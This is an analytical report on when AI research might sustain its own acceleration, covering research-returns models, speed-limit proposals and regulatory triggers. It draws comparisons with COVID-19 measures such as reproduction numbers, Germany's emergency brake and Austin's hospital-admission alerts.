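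Hiring raises the rate of increase only while the staff is growing. If 1 per cent more researchers adds 0.3 per cent to the flow of improvements, doubling the staff in a year adds 21 percentage points to that year's rate of increase. This is almost the same as the 22 per cent that the self-sustaining company in the first section gets from feedback alone.

**Late adoption.** A company can speed up by adopting a method its rivals already use. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argued in November 2026 that this explains Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it began using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to make models reason, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, by adopting the same method, and Anthropic's speedup only looks like self-improvement because coding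 agents had become good by then. The timing fits this account but doesn't rule out help from AI, which had also improved between the two dates.

A new method can speed up progress once without causing continued acceleration. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models, 2.3 times the 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If the change had taken a year, the rate of increase during that year would have been 85 per cent, and the formula would have predicted 10x within another 21 months. Instead, the index kept rising in a straight line. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research after interviewing the people responsible, but said it could not publish the details.

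Several temporary causes can also speed up progress at the same time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has improved about seven times as fast since February 2026. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pretraining, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and then used computing power it could not previously exploit. With an alarm based on the rate of increase, temporary boosts like these are the easiest to mistake for a feedback loop.

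### Speed limits

Some proposals would limit the speed of AI progress directly. Forethought suggests that a company work out how fast it could safely improve its overall capabilities and commit not to go faster. The commitment would reassure rivals that the company was not racing ahead. Forethought would allow an exception if keeping to it meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Chan and colleagues list a similar option for governments, a limit on how much capabilities may increase within a given period. They warn that if such a power were badly designed, a government could use it to slow down every company except one it favoured.

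These limits cap the pace of progress rather than its acceleration, because they set a maximum gain per period. Suppose a company's baseline is 4 index points a quarter and a rule allows 8, which caps the multiple at 2x. If the company goes from 4 points in one quarter to 8 in the next, it complies even though its multiple has doubled in three months. If it instead gains 9 points every quarter for three years, it breaks the rule even though its multiple's rate of increase is zero.

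A binding limit is better placed on the level of the speedup than on its rate of increase. A rule that let the speedup multiple double no more than once a year would still allow a company to go from 1x to 32x in five years.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), written for Anthropic, discusses a different proposal, from OpenAI's Pachocki. Companies would agree on "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. This would restrict capability itself, so a company could approach each limit at any speed but would then have to wait.

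A limit of either kind also depends on measuring the right thing. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not capture. At a rate of 14 points a year, that difference is about a year and a half of progress, which a cap on pretraining loss alone would have missed. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that such a cap would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

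The rate of increase is still useful for preparing a speed limit. If D in the formula is the limit instead of a danger level, T is the time until the company reaches the limit. A company at 1.5x whose multiple doubles every year would reach a 2x limit in five months, so a regulator would have only that long to set up compliance checks.

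## When does AI research sustain its own acceleration?

A forecast of the time left is least reliable when growth sustains its own acceleration, so a regulator needs a way to tell whether it does. As the first section explained, the threshold is a total elasticity, E, of 1. Simple economic models show what moves AI research across it.

### The gap in Good's argument

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good made the best-known case for expecting runaway AI progress. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it "could design even better machines", and those could do the same in turn. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow.

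The argument leaves out how much better each machine is. Suppose the second machine is 10 per cent better than the first, the third is 5 per cent better than the second, and each later gain is half the one before. The improvement never stops, but no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Cunningham and colleagues similarly object that even full automation of AI research need not cause an explosion, because ideas may become harder to find or something else may hold the research back.

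The usual name for this process, recursive self-improvement, is too vague to establish when it begins. As METR (2026) pointed out in July, some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for AI that improves itself without human help. Feedback in the first sense has existed for a long time, so a trigger needs a threshold for how strong the feedback is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also places the onset at a threshold of feedback strength rather than at a particular level of intelligence.

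### Two drags on research

Economists usually start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Applied to AI, it gives the flow of algorithmic improvements as

Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β),

where L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

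The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many improvements in a given time. λ is lower if some of them repeat each other's work. At 0.5, doubling the number of researchers produces only 41 per cent more improvements.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed staff can keep efficiency growing by the same percentage forever. If β is 1, a fixed staff adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage growth shrinks. In that case, a company that had been tripling its efficiency every year and then froze its staff would gain 110 per cent in the first year, 52 per cent in the second and 34 per cent in the third.

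Dividing the equation by A gives the pace, g, and taking growth rates gives

ġ/g = λℓ − βg,

where ℓ is the growth rate of research labour. This is the equation from the first section again, with a total elasticity of 1 − β and an outside push of λℓ. The pace holds steady when g = (λ/β)ℓ. The ratio λ/β is therefore the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research labour, which is the returns to research, r, as long as labour is the only kind of effort.

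### When AI supplies the labour

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, K. If doubling algorithmic efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, its research labour is L = KA. Putting this into the Jones equation gives

Ȧ = δ K^λ A^(1+λ−β).

The exponent on A is the total elasticity, so E = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency now doubles the workforce, which multiplies the pace by 2^λ, but it also makes new ideas harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β. The pace therefore rises if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

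Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each takes only 1.5 times as many (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed grows more slowly than the number of researchers. If the number of papers needed also doubled each time, every doubling would take two months.

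The step L = KA is open to challenge, because A measures how efficiently a company trains models, not how efficiently it runs them. Better training makes a company's AI researchers more capable but doesn't increase their number. Chan and colleagues get the same equation by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they admit is questionable. The assumption could be too cautious, since even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

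### Two meanings of r

Ord's r is the exponent, here 1 + λ − β, not the ratio λ/β. Both equal 1 when λ = β, but otherwise their values almost always differ.

| λ | β | Returns r = λ/β | Total elasticity E = 1 + λ − β | Time for each doubling of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 | 13% less than the last |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 29% less than the last |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Same as the last |
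| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 23% more than the last |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 52% more than the last |

A rule that required action at "r = 1.5" would cover the first two rows if r meant the ratio, but only the second if it meant the exponent. Confusing the two is easy to overlook when β is close to 1, because they are then nearly equal. With the values that Chan and colleagues use, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, both are about 1.39.

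The ratio r shows which side of the threshold the loop is on. The exponent E shows this too, and also how fast the pace will change, because E − 1 is the feedback term in the equation for the rate of increase. The first two rows both have an r of 2, but at a pace of 1.1 the rate of increase is 22 per cent a year in the first and 55 per cent in the second.

If E stays above 1 by a fixed amount, doubling times shrink so quickly that the model reaches infinite efficiency on a definite date. In Forethought's toy model, this happens after eight months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this in reality, since the model would stop fitting before then. He also shows that progress can keep accelerating without any such date. For example, if Ȧ is proportional to A ln A, E gets closer to 1 but always stays above it. Self-sustaining acceleration is therefore a weaker claim than an explosion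 to infinity, and it is enough for a trigger.

### The loop with people still in it

People still do part of the research in 2026, so L = KA describes a possible future. The baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues does not require full automation. It adds up the two effects described in the first section, a self-feedback loop from existing methods to new ones and a core loop that runs through AI capabilities.

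Write ε(Y, X) for the percentage rise in Y when X rises by 1 per cent. With C for AI capabilities, acceleration sustains itself when

E = ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The first term is the self-feedback loop, which equals 1 − β in the Jones equation, and the product is the core loop. If the self-feedback term is 0.5, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capabilities by 2 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capabilities adds 0.2 per cent to the flow of improvements, E is 0.5 + (2 × 0.2) = 0.9. Progress then slows without outside help. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the 0.2 rises to 0.3, E becomes 1.1.

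The condition is easier to connect to data if all research inputs are combined into one quantity, research effort, R. Capabilities then affect the flow of improvements only by adding to effort, so the core loop is λ × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A). Subtracting the self-feedback from both sides and dividing by β gives

r × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The three factors are the returns to research (r), the effect of AI capabilities on research effort, and the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capabilities. Researchers have no agreed unit for capabilities, but the unit cancels out when the last two factors are multiplied. Their product, q, is the percentage by which research effort rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is then rq > 1, and the total elasticity is E = 1 + β(rq − 1).

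Researchers also differ over what counts as effort. Chan and colleagues count only labour and hold computing power roughly fixed, which gives a lower r than counting every input. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) make the same adjustment in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, where they cut their r for chip technology from 5 to 3 by assuming that human thinking makes up 60 per cent of the inputs. Here r counts every input, so this adjustment belongs in q.

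### Returns after automation and returns now

If rq exceeds 1 today, with people still doing part of the work, acceleration in AI research is already sustaining itself. This is easy to confuse with the claim that r exceeds 1, which means only that progress would accelerate if AI did all the research and effort grew in step with efficiency.

If r is 1.4 and q is 0.3, meaning that 1 per cent more efficiency adds 0.3 per cent to research effort, rq is 0.42, far below the threshold of 1. Full automation would raise rq to 1.4. It would cross the threshold when q reached about 0.71 (1/1.4), before research was fully automated. If r is 0.8, rq stays below 1 even at full automation, unless better algorithms add more than proportionally to effort.

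The published evidence fits the first claim better than the second. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 but conclude that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures give a full product of about 0.6 when r is about 1. These results are compatible because the estimates of r come from data on human researchers and describe the acceleration that automation would make possible.

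A trigger set at r = 1 would therefore be a poor warning. It could have fired in March 2025, when Forethought gave reasons to think r was already above 1, even though people were doing almost all of the research. Automation can push the loop across the threshold by raising q, even if r stays the same. A useful trigger therefore has to be set on the full product, or on E. The main use of r is to show in advance how much automation it would take for the loop to reach the threshold.

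The share of code that AI writes, or of research tasks that it does, shows how much AI contributes now, whereas q depends on how much more it contributes each time it improves. An AI system could write all of a company's code, but q would be zero if its more capable successor did not speed up research any further.

Automation can also cause a large speedup that does not last. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading company could already run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if AI systems could do such work at about today's running costs. If a company's research labour grew a hundredfold and λ were 0.5, its pace of progress would rise tenfold even if r were well below 1, but would then fall as ideas got harder to find. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* separates the two stages, giving a median estimate of an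 eightfold initial speedup and a probability of about 60 per cent that progress then accelerates further. During the initial speedup, the multiple and its rate of increase would both be high, whether progress later accelerated or slowed.

Even a fading loop can greatly change AI. In another of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and efficiency takes a month to double just after full automation. Each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last, but AI software still becomes about 30 times as good in a little under a year. A regulator who took no action because rq was below 1 could miss this improvement.

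### Chips and money

The analysis so far holds computing power fixed. But AI can also help design and make chips, and revenue from AI can be used to buy them. Davidson and colleagues separate three feedback loops, through software, chip technology and chip production, and add up their values of r. If AI has automated the work in each loop, progress accelerates when the total exceeds 1.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), gives the general theory for any number of sectors whose discoveries help one another. A matrix replaces the single number E. Each entry is the percentage rise in one sector's flow of improvements when another sector's technology improves by 1 per cent. As Cunningham and colleagues report, acceleration sustains itself when the matrix's dominant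 eigenvalue is greater than 1.

For example, suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, β is 1 for both, and λ is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips. Better software and better chips both add to the AI workforce, so the matrix is:

| | Software improves by 1% | Chips improve by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the flow of software improvements | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Rise in the flow of chip improvements | 0.5% | 0.5% |

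Either sector alone would slow down, because r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips, both below 1. But suppose software improves by 7 per cent and chips by 5 per cent. AI labour then rises by about 12 per cent, which raises the flow of software improvements by 8.4 per cent and the flow of chip improvements by 6 per cent. Each flow has grown by 1.2 times the percentage improvement in its own technology, so both sectors speed up. This factor of 1.2 is the dominant eigenvalue, and here it equals the sum of the two values of r.

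A trigger that covered only software would miss this combined loop. But people would probably have more time to notice the loop, because new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, while a company can use better software almost at once.

Cunningham and colleagues add the economic loops. More capable AI raises output, which can mean a country's GDP or one company's revenue, and the money pays for more chips and data. The strengths of three channels then have to sum to more than 1:

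- the core loop through better algorithms, which is rq
- a loop in which revenue pays for training compute and data, and these raise capabilities directly
- a loop in which revenue pays for the computing power that runs experiments and AI researchers, and these lead to better algorithms

In the second channel, a company could train a larger model, earn more from it and use the money to train an even larger one. This does not require better algorithms.

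These loops make it hard to separate feedback from outside inputs. One of the companies in the first section had an outside push of 0.50 a year and a feedback term of −0.33. Suppose revenue from its AI paid for the expansion that produced 0.40 of that push. If an auditor counted this part as feedback, the feedback term would become +0.07 and the outside push 0.10. The company's pace would still be rising by 17 per cent a year, but the auditor would conclude that the acceleration could sustain itself. A trigger on the returns therefore has to specify whether chips bought with AI revenue count as outside inputs. For now, outside investors supply most of the money that AI companies spend, so part of this loop depends on how investors respond to better AI.

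### What can pull the loop back below 1

The feedback can weaken as AI improves, because research needs more than AI labour. Experiments are the most disputed case. Extra AI researchers add almost nothing near the kind of compute ceiling described in the previous section, so the core loop falls towards zero and leaves E close to 1 − β.

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how well labour can replace computing power at leading AI companies. In their baseline model, labour replaces computing power easily, so limited computing power need not stop an acceleration. When they allowed for experiments that have to grow along with the largest AI models, labour could hardly replace computing power at all. Whether computing power would stop an acceleration therefore depends mainly on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what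 will work at full scale.

Forethought gives reasons to think that small experiments often predict results at larger scale. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also save computing power by catching errors before an experiment starts and stopping it as soon as the result is clear. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. But they make the largest training runs more efficient in the same proportion. If experiments have to grow in proportion to those runs to stay useful, a company with a fixed stock of chips can run no more experiments than before.

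This is hard to determine from past data because computing power was growing throughout. Some of the progress that estimates of r attribute to researchers may have come from new chips. Researchers may also have been making the easy discoveries available at each new scale of computing, and with fixed hardware there would be no new scale. Forethought roughly halved its estimate of r to allow for these problems.

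Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. This method may also suit AI research, since agents can often test a change quickly. In biology, they may have to wait for slow and expensive laboratory work.

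Some research tasks may also be hard to automate, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Suppose every project needs a fixed mix of tasks, AI does 80 per cent of them almost instantly, and people move to the remaining 20 per cent. Research then goes five times as fast as with people alone, and running more copies of the AI makes no difference. If the next models cut the human share to 10 per cent, the speedup rises to ten times. If this takes a 50 per cent rise in efficiency, q is about 1.7 during the change, higher than in the fully automated case. If the last 10 per cent proves impossible to automate, q drops to zero.

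*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better technology. It increases the research that AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. When people are the bottleneck, only the second effect helps much, so an improvement that makes AI cheaper to run could greatly raise measured efficiency but barely strengthen the feedback loop.

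Long training runs also slow acceleration, since the largest can take three months or more. Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten them. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain in training efficiency cuts each run to a third of its length and leaves a tenfold gain for a better model. Ord argues that the length of the training cycle also determines whether growth can be truly explosive.

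Finally, r has to fall as software approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how far away they are. The distance matters because, with a constant E, the pace is proportional to A^(E−1), so a loop just above the threshold needs a very large software improvement before it becomes a runaway. If E is 1.2 and software can improve only another hundredfold, the pace will rise by a factor of 2.5 at most. A tenfold rise would need a 100,000-fold improvement, compared with about 360-fold if E is 1.39.

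### Growth spurts

AI will probably improve some parts of model development more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a growth spurt, in which acceleration sustains itself for a while and then stops.

Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only the second. If AI halves the second process's compute three times, the total falls from 100 units to 75, then 62.5, then about 56. Overall efficiency rises by 33 per cent the first time, 20 per cent the second and 11 per cent the third. It can never more than double from its starting level unless AI also starts to improve the first process.

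A low limit on the gains from one method has the same effect. If the low-level programs that run a model's calculations already use 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double their efficiency. Early gains from AI researchers may come mostly from work like this, because checking whether a program runs faster takes little compute, while checking whether a new model design is better can take a large training run.

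A reading of E above 1 therefore applies only to the time when it was measured. If E is 1.2 at a pace of 1.1 and the spurt ends after a year, the pace will have risen by about a quarter. A trigger based on the returns would have correctly identified self-sustaining acceleration, but a pause lasting years would be excessive. One remedy is to record which parts of development AI is improving and how much each still contributes to total cost. If the gains all come from a part whose share is shrinking, the acceleration is likely to stop soon.

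### Narrow and broad acceleration

The loop depends on AI being good at improving algorithms, not at medicine, management or law. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from broad capabilities, which affect the wider economy, and count only the narrow ones towards E.

Broad capabilities accelerate under a different condition. Each 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency may change the effect of further efficiency gains on these capabilities, and E plus that percentage change must exceed 1. Suppose E is 1.2, but each 1 per cent rise in efficiency weakens the effect by 0.3 per cent, giving a total of 0.9. At a pace of 1.1, algorithmic progress speeds up by 22 per cent a year while the growth of broad capabilities slows by 11 per cent a year. This could happen if, for example, practical skills depended on data that better algorithms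 could not replace.

In practice the distinction would be less clear. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to cover tasks whose results are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming as well as AI research. A regulator worried about cyberattacks might need to act on such an acceleration even if it had little effect on the rest of the economy. For a regulator concerned mainly with jobs, a warning at the same point could come too early. Narrow progress might also spread suddenly. A system optimizing only for scores on research benchmarks could discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field.

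## What do epidemics teach about case counts, growth rates and reproduction numbers?

Public health authorities faced a similar choice during the COVID-19 pandemic. They could act on the number of cases, on how fast cases were growing, or on the reproduction number, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. The UK published estimates of all three, Germany wrote a case count into law, and the city of Austin, Texas, based its restrictions on hospital admissions.

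### Measuring an outbreak

The simplest measure of an epidemic is a count. Prevalence is the number or share of people infected at a given moment, and incidence is the number of new infections in a given period, such as a week. The daily case counts in the news were a partial measure of incidence because they included only infections that tests had found.

The growth rate, k, is how fast the number of new infections is rising, in per cent a day. (Epidemiologists usually write it as r, but it is unrelated to the returns to research.) If new infections double every three days, k is ln 2 divided by 3, or 23 per cent a day, continuously compounded.

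The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each case infects. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is its value in a population where nobody is immune. The effective reproduction number, which is what "R" usually means, is its value given the population's current immunity and precautions. If R₀ is 3 and half the population is immune, the effective R is about 1.5. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1.

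R contains no information about time. *The R value and growth rate* (2022), the UK Health Security Agency's guide to its estimates, gives the example of two diseases with an R of 2. An infected person might take days to infect two others with one disease, and years with the other. The diseases differ in their generation time, T, the average time from a person's infection to the infections that person causes.

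### Getting R from the growth rate

Early in an outbreak, officials can calculate the growth rate, k, from daily counts of new cases. They rarely know who infected whom, so they have to infer the reproduction number, R, from k. *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (Wallinga and Lipsitch, 2006) showed that this requires the whole distribution of generation times, not just the average.

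Suppose infections are growing steadily at the rate k, and g(a) is the share of transmissions that happen a days after the infector's own infection. The number of new infections a days ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−ka). Today's infections equal R times the past numbers, weighted by g(a), so

1/R = ∫ e^(−ka) g(a) da.

If every transmission happens exactly T days after infection, R = e^(kT). If generation times instead have an exponential distribution with mean T, so that many are short and a few are very long, R = 1 + kT.

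If cases double every three days and the average generation time is five days, kT is about 1.16. R is then 2.2 if generation times are exponentially distributed, 3.2 if they are all the same, and about 2.9 if they cluster around five days with a standard deviation of two. An epidemic with varied generation times needs a lower R to grow at the same speed because people who infect others early start new chains of infection sooner, which more than makes up for those who infect others late.

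To stop an epidemic growing, a government has to prevent a share 1 − 1/R of transmissions. That share is 54 per cent if R is 2.2 and 69 per cent if R is 3.2, even though the daily case counts would be identical.

In a more extreme example from Wallinga and Lipsitch, a hepatitis C epidemic grew by about 9.6 per cent a year with a generation time of around 20 years, so R could be 2.9 or 6.8 depending on the formula. For the 1918 influenza, which grew by 20 per cent a day with a generation time of just under three days, the two formulas give 1.57 and 1.77, and the generation times observed in Japanese households give 1.73. The choice of formula matters less for influenza because the epidemic grew less within each generation.

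Uncertainty about the average generation time has a similar effect. Dagpunar, in a contribution to a Royal Statistical Society discussion, used six published estimates of the generation time to estimate R for the Delta variant of the coronavirus as of 15 May 2021. R was 1.17 with an average generation time of three days and 1.51 with an average of nearly seven. Delta's estimated advantage in transmissibility over the earlier Alpha variant ranged from 43 to 115 per cent. But all six calculations put R above 1 for Delta and below 1 for Alpha, so it was much more certain that Delta was growing and Alpha shrinking than how large R was for either.

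### A large shrinking outbreak and a small growing one

Suppose one region has 1,000 cases and an R of 0.9, while another has 10 cases and an R of 1.5. The generation time is the same in both.

| Generation | New cases, first region | New cases, second region | Total so far, first region | Total so far, second region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 3 | 729 | 34 | 3,439 | 81 |
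| 6 | 531 | 114 | 5,217 | 322 |
| 9 | 387 | 384 | 6,513 | 1,133 |
| 12 | 282 | 1,297 | 7,458 | 3,872 |

The second outbreak overtakes the first in new cases after about nine generations. By then the first has infected nearly six times as many people, and its total stays higher until the fourteenth generation. If its R stays at 0.9, the first outbreak will never infect more than 10,000 people, while the second will keep growing until immunity or a change in behaviour stops it.

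A rule that required action whenever R exceeded 1 would not trigger action in the first region, even though hospitals there have far more patients. A threshold of 500 cases per generation would trigger action there immediately, but not in the second region until the tenth generation, when the outbreak would be 58 times its original size. Neither rule shows how much time is left, because that also depends on the generation time. Nine generations take 45 days if each lasts five days, but 180 years if each lasts 20 years, as for hepatitis C.

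R is also hardest to measure when an outbreak is small. If R is 1.5 and each of the 10 cases infects others randomly and independently, there is about a 12 per cent chance that the next generation will be no larger than the first. Outbreaks in which a few people infect many others are even less predictable. UKHSA warns that low case numbers also make the growth rate uncertain.

### British alert levels

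UKHSA's record of published R estimates runs from 29 May 2020 to 23 December 2022. The last estimates for England put R between 1.0 and 1.2 and the growth rate between 0 and 4 per cent a day. Several modelling groups contributed to each range. No particular value of R automatically changed the rules, but in May 2020 the government announced a system meant to work more like a trigger.

It had five alert levels, and the announcement defined the level as R plus the number of infections. The Council of the Isles of Scilly's *Prime Minister's address to the nation on coronavirus* (2020) repeats this formula. The Conversation's *Coronavirus* explains that the formula makes no sense as arithmetic, because R is usually around 1 and infections can number in the thousands, so R would hardly affect the sum. The two regions above would score 1,000.9 and 11.5, and raising the first region's R from 0.9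 to 1.5 would add only 0.6 to its score.

The plus sign probably just meant that both quantities mattered. The next day, Johnson (2020) said in *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* that R and the number of cases would be the main factors in setting the level, which would determine the social distancing rules. That left open how much weight each should have when they suggested different levels.

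Officials soon looked for more precise criteria. On 27 May the Joint Biosecurity Centre, a government body, asked its modelling advisory group, SPI-M-O, whether it supported using one principal indicator for each change of alert level, along with some secondary considerations (SPI-M-O, 2020). In the draft included in *COVID-19 alert level change criteria*, the Centre asked whether estimated counts of new infections should be the principal indicator for every change.

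The alert level depended heavily on judgement. The official method, reproduced in West Bridgford Wire's *UK Covid Alert levels explained*, describes the decision as "not an automated or purely statistical process". By December 2021, the alert level was separate from government decisions on restrictions, according to the BBC's *Covid*. It had become a public description of the risk rather than a trigger. The government suspended the system in March 2023, according to a later update to UKHSA's *UK COVID-19 alert level methodology* (2021).

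### The German emergency brake

Germany's federal "emergency brake" was much closer to automatic. According to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2021), national law imposed restrictions on a district if its seven-day total of new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 people for three days in a row. The restrictions included limits on meeting other people, a curfew from 10pm to 5am, and rules for shops, restaurants and hotels. State governments did not need to pass regulations of their own. The restrictions ended after the total had been below 100 per 100,000 on five consecutive working days.

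The law was in force from 23 April to 30 June 2021. Parliament passed it because the states had not consistently applied an earlier brake they had agreed with the federal government. A simple count had an advantage here because nobody had to interpret a model or exercise discretion. The text printed by the Bundestag specified that the figures had to be those of the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency.

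But the rule was the same whether the figure was rising or falling, and however fast. A district that had risen from 50 to 101 in a week faced the same restrictions as one that had fallen from 200 to 101. Restrictions began two days after the third day above the threshold. By then, the figure would be near 150 in a district where it doubled every week, but only about 106 where it rose by 10 per cent a week.

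Growth did influence the choice of threshold. Germany's federal health ministry argued that earlier measures, which began at 50 cases per 100,000 people, had not been effective enough to prevent a doubling to 100. The rule for lifting restrictions was also stricter than the rule for imposing them, which made a district near 100 less likely to switch back and forth every few days.

### Hospital admissions in Austin

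*Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes an alert system in Austin that used a count as its trigger, the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions. The thresholds came from a model of the whole epidemic. Austin wanted to keep its intensive care units from running out of beds and to spend as little time as possible under severe restrictions.

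The researchers chose hospital admissions because they gave the clearest early sign of a coming surge. Case counts rose and fell with the amount of testing, deaths came weeks after infection, and the number of patients in hospital depended partly on how long they stayed.

The system had four stages. The team estimated that, in a population without immunity, R would be 2.29 in the mildest stage and 1.02 in the strictest, a stay-at-home order. They assumed that each stage cost ten times as much per day as the next mildest. They then searched for the thresholds that minimised the total cost while leaving at least a 95 per cent chance of staying within intensive care capacity. The thresholds they found for tightening restrictions were 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day.

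They tested these thresholds and several other rules in 300 new simulations of the year from October 2020.

| Rule | What it measures | Median days in strictest stage | Chance of exceeding intensive care capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages, strictest at 120 | Daily hospital admissions | 14 | 2.7% |
| Four stages, strictest at 200 | Daily hospital admissions | 0 | 20% |
| Two stages, strictest at 90 | Daily hospital admissions | 65 | 1.7% |
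| French thresholds | Share of intensive care beds with COVID-19 patients | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard thresholds | New cases per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

The French thresholds did badly partly because intensive care beds fill late. By the time COVID-19 patients occupy 60 per cent of them, many more people who will need one are already infected. But the comparison doesn't prove that admissions are always the better indicator, because the team optimised its own thresholds for Austin and used the French and Harvard ones unchanged. The second row shows that the threshold matters too. Moving the strictest one from 120 to 200, with the same indicator, raised the chance of running out of beds from 2.7 to 20 per cent.

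Austin had used a version of the system since May 2020. In October, hospitals cut their estimate of the beds available for COVID-19 intensive care from 331 to 200, and the team lowered the thresholds for the two strictest stages. The city entered the strictest stage on 23 December, and the number of intensive care patients peaked just below 200 on 12 January. By late March, Austin's county had 73 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 for Texas as a whole. Other differences between the city and the rest of the state could explain part of that gap.

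Austin's trigger was a count, but its thresholds left enough time only if infections grew about as fast as the model predicted and people complied with each stage about as much as before. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the system could fail if people became less careful. They checked these assumptions every week and could recalculate the thresholds. A law like Germany's makes recalculating harder.

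### Why estimates of R come late

A common way to estimate R is to divide the number of new infections today by the number of people infected earlier, weighted by how infectious they should be today. Suppose half of all transmissions happen four days after infection and half happen six days after. If there were 100 new infections four days ago and 80 six days ago, the weighted number is 90. If there are 108 new infections today, R is 108/90, or 1.2.

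Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, tested this method and two others on a simulated epidemic in which R fell from 2.0 to 0.8 and later rose to 1.15. With perfect data and the correct generation times, this method accurately tracked even the sudden changes in R. One of the other methods, which assumes exponentially distributed generation times, gave values that were too low when R was well above 1.

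Real data are much worse, because nobody observes infections as they happen. People develop symptoms, get tested and go to hospital days or weeks later, and these delays vary from person to person, which makes sudden changes in R look gradual. The most recent infections are also missing from the data. If analysts don't correct for this, new infections appear to be falling at the end of the series, and the estimate of R is too low just when a warning would be most useful. Averaging over several days reduces random variation but adds delay if the average is assigned to the last day of the period.

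UKHSA says its estimates described transmission two to three weeks earlier. In three weeks, infections more than double if they grow by 4 per cent a day, and increase 128-fold if they double every three days.

The delay affected official advice in the summer of 2020. *SAGE 49 minutes* (2020) record that the government's scientific advisers estimated R in England at 0.8 to 1.0, with infections shrinking by 1 to 4 per cent a day. Yet the advisers thought R was probably above 1, because the estimates relied on old data and indicators that respond sooner were rising. *Government publishes changes to growth rates and R value* gave the public a similar warning. An automatic rule based on the published range would have treated the epidemic as stable or shrinking when the advisers thought it was probably growing.

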